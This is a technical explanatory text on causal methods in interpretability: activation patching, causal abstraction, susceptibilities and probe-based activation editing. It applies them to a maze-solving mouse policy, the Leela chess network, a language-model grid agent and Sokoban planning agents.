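A component is sufficient for an action if supplying its value makes the agent take the action when it otherwise would not. It is necessary if removing its value stops the agent from taking the action when it otherwise would. A component can pass either test and fail the other, as two variants of the toy policy show. The first variant replaces h1 in the formula with the larger of h1 and h2, so either unit alone can trigger a left move. The second replaces h1 with the smaller of the two, so a left move requires both units.

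| P(left) | Goal on left, set h1 to 0 | Goal on right, set h1 to 1 | h1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ(4·h1 − 2) | 0.88 → 0.12 | 0.12 → 0.88 | necessary and sufficient |
| σ(4·max(h1, h2) − 2) | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.12 → 0.88 | sufficient only |
| σ(4·min(h1, h2) − 2) | 0.88 → 0.12 | 0.12 → 0.12 | necessary only |

A researcher who only removes components would conclude that h1 does nothing in the "larger of" policy. The indirect effects through h1 and h2 are also each zero there, although the two units together carry all of the goal's influence. Testing in both directions or removing both units at once avoids this mistake for h1. A positive result for sufficiency doesn't show whether other components could also produce the same action.

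### Causal abstraction and interchange accuracy

Some hypotheses describe a whole procedure, such as "the network computes two values and then compares them". Geiger and colleagues treat both the hypothesis and the network as causal models, the first with a few meaningful variables and the second with many activations. The researcher assigns a set of activations to each variable in the hypothesis. The hypothesis is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention on a variable has the same result as the matching intervention on its activations.

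Their example is a task with four shapes in two pairs. The correct answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. The proposed procedure computes Y1, whether the first pair matches, and Y2, whether the second does, and answers True if Y1 = Y2. The base input is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), where only the first pair matches, so the answer is False. The source input is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), where only the second pair matches, so the answer is also False. If the base's value of Y1 is replaced with the source's, Y1 and Y2 both indicate a mismatch, and the procedure predicts True. If the network follows the procedure, copying the activations assigned to Y1 from source to base must therefore make it answer True, even though it answers False to both inputs. This is a demanding test because merely copying the source's answer would give False.

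Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such exchanges for which the network and the small model give the same output. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that scores 100% on more than half a million exchanges, covering every combination of its 81 inputs as base and sources. In trained networks, a variable often corresponds to a direction across many activations, and the researcher has to search for that direction before exchanging anything.

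The score needs a baseline because a unit with no effect can still agree with the model on some exchanges. Suppose the small model of the toy policy has one variable, the believed side of the goal, and outputs a move towards that side. The goal can be on either side in the base and in the source, which gives four combinations. If the researcher assigns the variable to h1 and takes the policy's more probable move as its output, all four exchanges agree with the model. If the researcher assigns it to h2, the policy always follows the base, which agrees with the model only in the two combinations where base and source have the goal on the same side. A unit with no effect therefore scores 50% overall but zero on the two combinations where the exchange should change the move, so those two are the ones to report.

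### Intervening on the training loss

All these experiments take the trained weights as given. A researcher can also ask how the weights depend on the situations the agent trained on. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proposed studying this with susceptibilities, which measure how a network would respond to a slight change in the reward function or in the mix of starting states. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) measured susceptibilities to changes in the mix of starting states.

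In their work, the quantity that training should reduce is the regret G, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's expected return. They sample many slightly altered copies of the trained network, favouring copies with low regret. For a component C, such as one layer, and a starting state s, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(L_C, G_s − G),

where L_C is the extra regret due to changes within C alone and G_s is the regret when every episode starts in s. A positive value means that making s more common in training would increase the effective complexity of C, which is roughly how finely its weights must be tuned to keep regret low. The estimate needs no retraining.

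Elliott and colleagues studied a mouse in an 11×11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training episodes and anywhere in the others. Agents typically moved up or left at random at first, then learned to head for the corner, and finally to go to the cheese wherever it was. At the start of the last stage, the agent performed about equally well from all starting states, but the susceptibilities fell into two groups. One contained the states where the mouse starts below or to the right of the cheese, which the corner-seeking policy had already handled. The researchers suggested that the network kept a simpler routine for these states.

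They tested this by editing activations. For each direction, they measured how strongly they had to push the activations towards those for a cheese on the opposite side before the network stopped preferring a move towards the real cheese. In a related set of agents, directions that stood out in the susceptibilities did need a stronger push. But if the routine were left over from the corner-seeking stage, the difference between directions should have been larger in agents that had passed through that stage than in agents that had skipped it. It was smaller, at 0.11 against 0.19. The two groups of states are therefore probably real, but this result contradicts the proposed explanation of their origin.

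A retraining experiment gave clearer evidence about learning. A few starting states with the cheese next to the corner had stood out in the earliest stage. When the researchers removed these states from training, 67% of agents reached the final stage, compared with 91% under normal training and 89% when they instead removed the mirror-image states at the opposite corner. The first set of states evidently helps the agent learn to follow the cheese. None of this shows which activations drive a particular move. The method has been tried only in a small deterministic grid where regret can be computed exactly, and its theory treats training as a form of Bayesian inference, which is not how the agents learned.

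### Matching the claim to the evidence

Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung, association, concerns how variables are related in observed data. The middle rung, intervention, concerns what happens on average when somebody changes a variable. The top rung, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung is not in general enough to answer questions on a higher one.

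Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should make no claim on a higher rung of the causal ladder than their evidence supports. Their examples are language models, but the argument also applies to policies. A probe on h2 supports the statement "the goal's side is decodable from h2". Exchanging h1 supports "changing h1 changes the move in the situations tested". Neither supports "h1 is the mechanism", which would require ruling out alternatives, or "the agent went left this time because of h1", which is a counterfactual claim.

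The last statement requires more than the action probabilities. Suppose the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and moves left if it is below P(left). With the goal on the left, P(left) is 0.88, so the agent moves left on a draw of 0.30. If h1 had been 0, P(left) would have been 0.12 and the agent would have moved right on the same draw, so h1 made the difference. On a draw of 0.05, the agent would have moved left either way. Among all left moves with the goal on the left, h1 made the difference in (0.88 − 0.12)/0.88, or about 86%. A program with a different rule for turning random numbers into moves could have the same action probabilities under every intervention but a different percentage.

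Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without further assumptions. Such claims are easier to verify for agents in simulators. Déletang and colleagues point out that an analyst with full access can reset an episode, keep the random seed, change one thing and run it again. The rerun shows what would have happened if h1 had been 0. To find out what would have happened if the agent had "believed" the goal was on the right, the analyst must first know which activations make up that belief.

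Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported, for instance when a paper described a patching result as having found "the circuit". They assigned each claim's rung partly by its verb, and a word like "encodes" may be only a convention of the field, so the figure measures how common loose wording is, not how many findings are false.

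Joshi and colleagues also argue that success on one task is a guide to other situations only if it rules out explanations that would fail there. They are replying to Nanda and others, who argued in 2025 that researchers should judge interpretability by whether it helps with well-chosen practical tasks and worry less about identifying the true mechanism. For example, a monitor that predicts the toy policy's moves from h2 performs as well as one that uses h1, but only until a new input makes the two units disagree. From then on, the h2 monitor's predictions are wrong.

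## Exchanging activations between two situations by activation patching

A trained network has thousands of activations, and two ordinary observations differ in many ways at once, whereas the toy policy had only two units to test and two inputs that differed in one respect. Activation patching is a systematic way to exchange activations between observations in a trained network. Researchers developed most of its conventions on language models, and the maze and chess studies adapted them to game boards.

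### The procedure

1. Build counterfactual pairs. Choose a situation in which the agent shows the behaviour of interest (the clean input), then change one feature so that the agent acts differently (the corrupted input).
2. Record activations. Run the network on both inputs and save the activations and the action probabilities.
3. Patch one site. Run the network on one input again, but overwrite the activations at a single site with those from the other run. The site may be a channel, one board square in one layer, or the output of an attention head. The later layers then compute as usual.
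4. Measure how far the output has moved from what it was without the patch.
5. Repeat this for every site and many pairs, and compare the sites.

The choice of measure in step 4 can affect which components patching identifies. Suppose the mouse stands at a fork, with the cheese up in the clean maze and to the right in the corrupted one. The logit for "up" minus the logit for "right" is 2 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. If copying some clean channels into the corrupted run raises the difference to 1, the patch has recovered (1 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 0.75 of the gap. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends this normalised logit difference over the probability of the correct answer. A measure based on probability can miss components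 that work against the correct answer, because that probability may already be close to zero in the corrupted run, so restoring such a component can hardly lower it.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching large sites first, such as everything a layer holds at one position, then smaller sites within those that show an effect. An ordinary patch changes the input of every later component that reads from the site. Path patching sends the copied value to only one chosen component, while the rest receive the original. This can show whether a component affects the output directly or only through another component.

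The comparison in step 5 is essential because patching almost any site changes the output a little. A channel that shifts the mouse's preference by 0.3 logits is interesting only if most other channels shift it by much less.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Denoising, as Heimersheim and Nanda call it, copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test which sites are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test which sites are necessary for the behaviour. The two tests can disagree when components work in parallel, as the variants of the toy policy showed.

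Noising and denoising also give different results when components work in sequence. In a hypothetical example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a language model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already contains the result of every earlier step.

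The same thing happens near an agent's output. If a researcher copies the activations that directly determine the action, the action will change regardless of which concept the pair was meant to test. A successful patch in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the site represents the cheese, since it may represent only the chosen move.

### Designing the pair

Patching can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds those that register the language. Neither finds components that respond in the same way to both prompts, such as any that register that the sentence is about a location. In a maze, the choice of pair has the same effect:

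| What differs between the two mazes | What stays the same | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the cheese | Walls and mouse | The cheese's position and everything computed from it, including the next move |
| Walls | Position of the cheese | Whatever a component carries besides the cheese's position |
| One wall, so that the route to the cheese starts in another direction | Cheese, mouse and all other walls | The direction of the next step |
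| Whether there is any cheese | Walls and mouse | The presence of cheese at that spot |

Narrow pairs like those in the third row suit exploration because they leave few explanations for an effect. To confirm a finished hypothesis, a researcher should instead vary everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. If the behaviour persists, the hypothesis has passed a much harder test. Causal scrubbing formalises this idea.

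The corrupted input should also be one that the network could plausibly receive. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting factual prompts for the language model GPT-2 XL: adding random noise to the words that name the subject, and replacing the subject with a similar one. Noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16. Replacement produced a peak that hardly stood out and was between a fifth and a half as high, depending on the settings. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it doesn't normally enter, which breaks mechanisms unrelated to the question. In a board game, the equivalent of replacing the subject is using another legal position.

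### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues applied the method to their maze-solving mouse. They moved the cheese around and looked at each of the 128 channels about halfway through the network. In eleven of them, a patch of positive activations moved with the cheese. They hypothesised that these channels affect behaviour only by carrying the cheese's position. If so, replacing their activations with those from an unrelated maze should not change the mouse's behaviour when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the cheese is elsewhere in the other maze, the mouse should behave as though its own cheese had moved there.

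Mini and colleagues tested this in 200 mazes at the decision square, the fork where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate. Patching the eleven channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. This difference is good evidence that the channels influence the mouse by carrying information about the cheese's position. They also carry something else that affects its actions, as the researchers acknowledge, since patching sometimes changed the action even when the cheese's position was the same.

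The 40% counts any change in the most likely action, even one that isn't a step towards the new cheese position, so it is not a success rate. Individual examples suggest that the direction was often wrong. When the patched channels came from a maze with the cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually headed for the top right instead. The figure also depends on how often the two cheese positions require different moves, and on the other 117 channels, which still come from the original maze.

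A comparison with other channels gave weaker support. In 30 mazes, the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over all open squares:

| Patched channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As predicted, only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's position varied. But if these channels carried only that position, the top-left figure should be close to zero, and it is higher than both figures for the random channels. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels that influence the policy strongly in general. They also point out that the average does not distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones at important squares.

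### Moving the target by hand

If a channel marks the cheese's position with a positive value, writing a positive value at another position should send the mouse there. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55, one of the eleven, to +5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Sometimes it ignored the edited location, just as the unedited mouse sometimes ignores the cheese. The researchers chose 5.5, about nine times the channel's normal value at the cheese, by trying different strengths on one maze.

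To measure this kind of control, they removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. Their score for a target is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest route,

P_path = (π(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t),

where t is the number of steps. For a route of three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.324 and the score is its cube root, 0.69. Taking the root allows a fair comparison of short and long routes, but it means that the score is not the probability of arriving.

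In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and setting one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0 gave 0.695. This gain compounds with each move, so on a ten-step route the chance of making every move without a detour rises from 1.3% to 2.6%. Control was weakest for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, and the unedited mouse seldom visits those squares either. Even for them, editing seven of the channels raised the score above that of the unedited policy.

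Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that other parts of the network also track the cheese. This is likely, but the comparison does not prove it, because the edits are also crude imitations of the activations that real cheese produces. Real cheese produces a pattern of ordinary values across several neighbouring activations, while the edit puts one number into a 16×16 grid that does not line up exactly with the 25×25 maze. A researcher could separate the two explanations by patching in the eleven channels from a run on the same maze with cheese on the target square. If the mouse still followed the target less reliably than it follows real cheese, something outside those channels must carry the missing information. Patching all 128 channels would reproduce the effect of real cheese exactly, because the later layers receive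 all their input through them.

### Other pairs in the same maze network

Mini and colleagues also used pairs that differed only in whether the maze contained cheese. With the mouse at its starting square, they computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations without cheese from the activations with it. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations at every step reduced the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the fork from 0.81 to 0.03 in 100 mazes. Adding the vector had almost no effect. The researchers think that the vector mostly represents "there is cheese here", rather than how much the mouse wants cheese. Subtracting it often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding it gives the network no new information. In line with this, a cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position.

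A similar vector for the top-right corner came from comparing a maze with a version whose open squares reach further into the corner. Adding it made the mouse more likely to head there, but subtracting it did not make this less likely.

Another part of the network stands out when two mazes differ in a single wall, so that the route to the cheese starts upwards in one and to the right in the other. The total activation of channel 121, in the last convolutional layer, differs sharply between two such mazes. When the cheese is in the training region and this total is high, the route to the cheese almost always leads up, and the mouse goes up. When the cheese is elsewhere, a high total no longer means that the cheese is up, but the mouse still goes up about 95% of the time. A probe trained on the original mazes would have labelled this channel "the cheese is up", but the later layers use it as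 a signal to go up. Setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%. The misgeneralised goal therefore seems to act partly through channels like this one, which reliably give the correct direction only when the cheese is in the training region.

### Look-ahead in the chess network

Jenner and colleagues used patching to test whether Leela's policy network looks ahead to future moves. They count each player's turn as one move, so the first move is the network's choice, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the network's next move. If the network looks ahead, information about the third move should influence its choice of the first. They guessed that the network would store this information on the third move's target square, where the piece will land.

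Most chess positions don't require look-ahead, so the researchers selected ones that probably do. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line of at least three moves. They discarded every puzzle in which a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. Of the rest, they kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each correct move at least 50% and the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which made the line predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

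The weak network also helped to choose the corrupted positions. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred variants by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece, and rejected illegal positions. It kept variants that lowered Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10% but reduced the weak network's log odds for that move by at most 0.2. The log odds of a move with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The program also rejected variants that clearly improved the player's position, since these may offer a better move. It then chose the remaining variant that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. The clean and corrupted positions therefore differ in a detail that strongly affects Leela's answer but has little effect on a shallow evaluation.

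The researchers patched by noising. They ran Leela on the clean position, replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the corrupted position, and measured how much the log odds of the correct move fell. In the early layers, the square with the changed piece mattered most, because nothing else differs in the input. In the last layers, it was the first move's target square, from which the network computes that move's score. In between, the third move's target square became important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, compared with an average of 0.55 for the most damaging of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle.

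A loss of 1.88 in log odds divides the odds by e^1.88, or about 6.6. The effect on the probability depends on where it starts:

| Probability of the correct move before the patch | After a loss of 0.55 | After a loss of 1.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 13% |
| 90% | 84% | 58% |
| 99% | 98% | 94% |

The selected puzzles all start at 50% or more, so the change from 50% to 13% is an extreme case rather than a typical one. A network that gives the right move a probability near 100% can lose 1.88 in log odds and still play that move almost every time.

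### A single attention entry

If the first move depends on information held at the third move's target square, some part of the network must carry that information to the first move's target square. Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. A head's attention pattern is a 64×64 table of weights that determine how much each square receives from every other square. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of the 4,096 weights in L12H12's table was the one from the third move's target square to the first move's.

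In over 10% of puzzles, setting only that entry to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. This is a remarkably large effect for one of the network's approximately 1.5 million attention entries. But in most puzzles the reduction was smaller than 1.5, so the network must usually have other routes for the information or depend on it less.

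Other heads seem to help work out what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with a longer winning line, they selected the heads that matched the piece making the third move and blocked them from carrying information away from that move's target square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This makes it harder to argue that the target square matters only in the current position, for example because it is next to the enemy king, since the type of piece would then have no obvious reason to matter.

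A probe provided further evidence. Given the first move's target square, it identified the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a randomly initialised copy of the network. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) has since extended this approach beyond games to networks that solve routing problems, using a probe to find a future decision and then intervening to test whether the network relies on it.

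### The effect of choosing solved puzzles

The selection made sense for finding a mechanism, because there is no reason to expect Leela to represent the winning line in a puzzle it fails. A patch on that line's squares would then show little, even if the network had looked ahead along a different line. But the figure of 1.88 applies only to difficult positions with forced lines that Leela solves. It doesn't measure how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games, or show what happens inside it when it fails, including any cases where it finds the solution in its middle layers and then overrides it. The probe's 92% accuracy has the same limit, because the third move would be harder to predict if the opponent had several good replies.

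The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the first two moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%. This usually happens when the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. When Jenner and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, nearly all the effects were much stronger in the same-square puzzles. In the other puzzles, removing the special entry in L12H12 did less damage than removing the head's other 4,095 entries. The claim about this single entry therefore applies mainly to same-square tactics.

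*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined this dependence on puzzle type in the same network, sorting puzzles by which moves share a target square. Each label has one digit per move, and moves with the same digit land on the same square, so in a 112 puzzle the first two moves share a square and the third lands on another. L12H12 mattered most in 112 puzzles, where patching it lowered the log odds by 0.73. In 111 puzzles, two heads in layer 11 mattered more, and in 122 and 123 puzzles no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 was also more important when the line ended in checkmate, while L12H17 was more important when it did not.

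Cruz also extended the search to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's target square had a strong effect in puzzles labelled 11223, a moderate one in 11234 and hardly any in 11233. The effects for the third move followed the same order in the corresponding three-move patterns, which suggests that the network uses similar mechanisms at different depths. The evidence for the seventh move is weaker, because probes decoded its target square poorly, though better than from a random network, and only 2,200 puzzles had lines that long. When the opponent's move, the second or fourth in the line, had a target square that no other move shared, patching that square had no clear effect, even though probes could decode it.

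Finally, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gives two different first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the third move's target square in one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines at once. The result suggests that information about both continuations affects the choice. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because when two moves share nearly all the probability, anything that lowers one move's probability raises the other's. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't decide between true planning and sophisticated pattern matching. The effects depend on particular capture patterns and on checkmate, which is consistent with pattern matching, but pattern matching less easily explains why the effects are similar at different depths.

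### Patching a language-model agent's map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to apply the same approach to GPT-OSS-20B. The model sees a complete text map of a grid with walls, writes out some reasoning and then chooses one step towards the goal. A small neural network used as a probe reconstructed about 70% of the map's cells from activations recorded just before the reasoning. On 11×11 grids its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The reconstructed maps showed the agent and the goal in roughly the right places but lacked many of the walls.

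Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's moves against its reconstructed map and found that, on average, 82.5% were optimal. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% would have been correct on the reconstructed one. They infer that many errors come from an inaccurate internal map and not from a failure to pursue the goal. This inference needs a baseline, because each step has only four options and often more than one is optimal, so some of the mistakes would be correct by chance even on an unrelated map. The real grid also predicted the moves slightly better than the reconstructed map, at about 87%.

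Patching could have shown whether the model uses the map. Arghal and colleagues built pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. They kept only pairs in which the two grids shared no optimal move and the model chose correctly in both, so a successful patch had to change the action. They patched in both directions, replacing activations at all of the grid's text, at only the changed cells, or at a boundary just before or after the reasoning. Patching a single layer (7, 15 or 23) never changed the chosen action in 456 runs. Patching every layer at once always changed it at the grid's text or at the last position before the answer, but not elsewhere. The action stayed the same in all 144 control runs where it should have.

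Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across layers, which is plausible given how language models work. If an experimenter patches the activations at the grid's text in layer 15, later positions have already attended to the original grid in layers 1 to 14. If the experimenter patches a boundary position instead, the positions after it can still attend to the original grid directly. The null result therefore shows only that no single tested layer controls the action, not that the model ignores the map. The measure was also insensitive. By the end of its reasoning, the model gives its chosen action a probability close to 1, so a patch could weaken that preference considerably without reversing it. The difference between the two actions' logits would have revealed such a change.

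The successful patches are also weak evidence about the map. Replacing the activations at every layer over the grid's text is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, and replacing them at every layer at the last position before the answer copies the finished decision. A more informative experiment would start by patching all layers over the grid's text, then patch fewer and fewer layers until the patch no longer changed the action.

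## Writing a concept into the agent by editing activations

Patching needs a second run that already contains the activations the researcher wants to insert. Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that the Sokoban agent stores a plan on the squares of the board and then follows it. The most direct test would be to insert a needlessly long plan and see whether the agent follows it. But an agent that plans well never makes that plan for that level, so there is no run to copy it from, and the researcher has to construct the activations. Mini and colleagues did this for the maze mouse by writing a large number into a single channel. Few concepts are represented by a single channel, but for many others a probe can supply the direction in which to edit the activations.

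### From a probe to an edit

Moving the activations h in the direction of a probe's weights w raises its logit w·h faster than any other movement of the same length. The simplest edit is therefore

h′ = h + w,

or h + αw if the researcher wants to adjust its strength. Plain addition raises the logit by w·w = |w|² wherever it started, which may be too little in one state and far more than necessary in another.

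Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) instead make the smallest edit that lifts the logit to a chosen value α. Writing p for the probe's weights, they look for the h′ closest to h that satisfies h′·p ≥ α. Movement at right angles to p lengthens the edit without changing the logit, so the best edit has the form h′ = h + cp. Its logit is h·p + c|p|², which reaches α when c = (α − h·p)/|p|². If the logit is already above α, no edit is necessary and c is zero. Together this gives

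h′ = h + (p/|p|²)·max(0, α − h·p).

The symbol α is thus a multiplier in the first method and a target for the logit in the second.

In a two-dimensional example, the probe for "the agent will push a box to the right off this square" has weights (2, 1), and the target logit is 10.

| Activations before | Logit before | After adding w | After the minimal edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 | (3, 0), logit 6 | (4.6, 0.8), logit 10 |
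| (5, 2) | 12 | (7, 3), logit 17 | (5, 2), logit 12 |

When a probe has several classes, an edit meant for one class can also change the logits of others. Suppose the weights for "up" are (1, 1). In the first row, the minimal edit for "right" also raises the logit for "up" from 0 to 5.4. To avoid this, Taufeeque and colleagues set the logits of all the other classes to 0 at the same time. In this example, only the point (10, −10) gives "right" a logit of 10 and "up" a logit of 0, and it is 12.7 units from the starting point instead of 4.0. The edit is this large because the two weight vectors point in similar directions and there are only two activations to change. The real probes read 192 activations per square, so there are many more ways to set all the logits at once.

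Neither formula determines how strong the edit should be. An edit that is too weak barely changes what the later layers compute, while one that is too strong produces off-distribution activations, and the agent may behave erratically for reasons unrelated to the concept. Taufeeque and colleagues tried a range of target logits for each probe and kept the most effective, which lay between 10 and 40. Bush and colleagues also found that very weak and very strong edits succeeded less often. Editing extra squares along the desired route helped when the edits were weak and did harm when they were strong. The success rate at the best of several strengths is likely to be somewhat inflated unless the researcher measures it again on new positions. If a random vector is used for comparison, its strength should be tuned in the same way.

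Editing an agent through a probe predates the Sokoban work. In *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022) changed activations in small steps, each in the direction that most reduced the probe's error, until the probe gave the desired answer. This also works with non-linear probes. With a linear probe for a yes-or-no concept, every step lies along the weight vector, so the procedure amounts to the minimal edit. In one experiment, they trained simulated cars to cross an intersection, then hid nearby traffic from one of two cars. Only 86% of trials then ended without a collision. Writing the true state of the road into that car's activations prevented collisions. They wanted to let a person pass information to an agent that had never learned to take instructions.

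### Giving the Sokoban agent a longer route

Bush and colleagues proposed that their Sokoban agent plans with two concepts that each label every square. One is Box Push Direction, introduced earlier. The other is Agent Approach Direction, which labels a square with the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or NEVER if it won't. If these labels make up the agent's plan, rewriting them should change its route.

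They built two sets of 200 levels, each made from 25 designs in eight rotated or reflected versions. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets lie in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short path or a long one. In the Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes stand next to targets, and the fourth can reach its target by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent chooses the short option.

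At every step, the researchers added the probe's vector for NEVER to the agent's activations at the squares of the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long route, until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the intervention with vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar length.

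| Edited layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors did better in every case, but the random ones succeeded surprisingly often. This is probably because the levels have only two routes, so any disturbance that steers the agent away from the short one is likely to send it down the long one. For the agent's route, the random vectors' success rates had a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points across the five random probes, so some must have worked well and others hardly at all. The most convincing result is for the box's route in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

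A further experiment supports this reading of the levels. When Bush and colleagues left out the NEVER part and marked only the start of the long route, success fell much more for the agent's route than for the box's. The high success rates for the agent's route therefore depend heavily on marking squares as NEVER. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network plans the agent's route mainly by avoiding squares labelled NEVER, and plans box routes more by extending the directions already marked.

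Two other observations make it unlikely that the edits merely disturbed the agent. In the example levels that Bush and colleagues show, the probes decoded a new route after four steps, and this route passed through unedited squares. The network had evidently extended the inserted fragment into a longer plan.

The other observation comes from 200 levels in which the agent normally fails. A box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. The obvious first move, pushing the near box onto its target, permanently blocks the corridor. Without extra time to compute, the agent solved none of these levels. Bush and colleagues then edited the activations to mark the square at the corridor's mouth as one the agent would step onto on its way in, and the agent solved levels it otherwise failed. Random damage to the activations would be unlikely to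 cause such an improvement. The effect also depended on the layer. In layer 2, this edit to the agent's route was highly successful, while an edit to the box's route, meant to make the agent push the near box aside, did no better than a random vector. In layer 3, the edit to the box's route was much more effective than the edit to the agent's route. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network checks for conflicts between its plans in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3.

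### Editing plans on hard levels

Handcrafted levels with two clear routes are a favourable setting for these edits. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their own DRC(3,3) agent on the hard levels of the standard Sokoban collection, where greedy play fails. They report that plain addition was not enough there and that they needed the more precise edit. Their four probes covered the two direction concepts, the box the agent will move next, and the target it will fill next. Their "average causal effect" is the share of about 24,000 edits after which the agent acted as the edit specified.

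| Probe | F1 | Target logit α | Average effect | Best-case effect | Three independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 30 | 49.3% | 82.5% | 87.0% |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 10 | 7.1% | 20.7% | 19.8% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 40 | 5.5% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 30 | 4.6% | 13.2% | 13.2% |

Only the box-direction probe gave strong control. The probe for the next box decoded its concept slightly better than the agent-direction probe, but edits made with it worked slightly less often.

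Taufeeque and colleagues used a best-case measure because many of the edits required bad moves. If a box has to go to a target in the middle of the room, pushing it against a wall can make the level unsolvable. They noticed that the agent tended to ignore edits that would lead to such a "naive deadlock". The network might use the box label and still reject the move, so an ignored edit does not show that the labels have no influence. For the best-case figure, they tried all three alternative directions for a box and counted a success if at least one worked without causing a naive deadlock.

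The higher figures do not confirm this explanation, however, because at least one success is more likely in three tries than in one, whatever causes the failures. If each try succeeds independently with probability q, the probability of at least one success in three is 1 − (1 − q)³, shown in the last column. For box direction, q = 0.493 gives 87.0%, and the best-case effect is lower than this. For the other three probes, the best-case effect is within one percentage point of the calculated value. It would be more direct to compare the average success of edits that lead to a deadlock with that of edits that do not.

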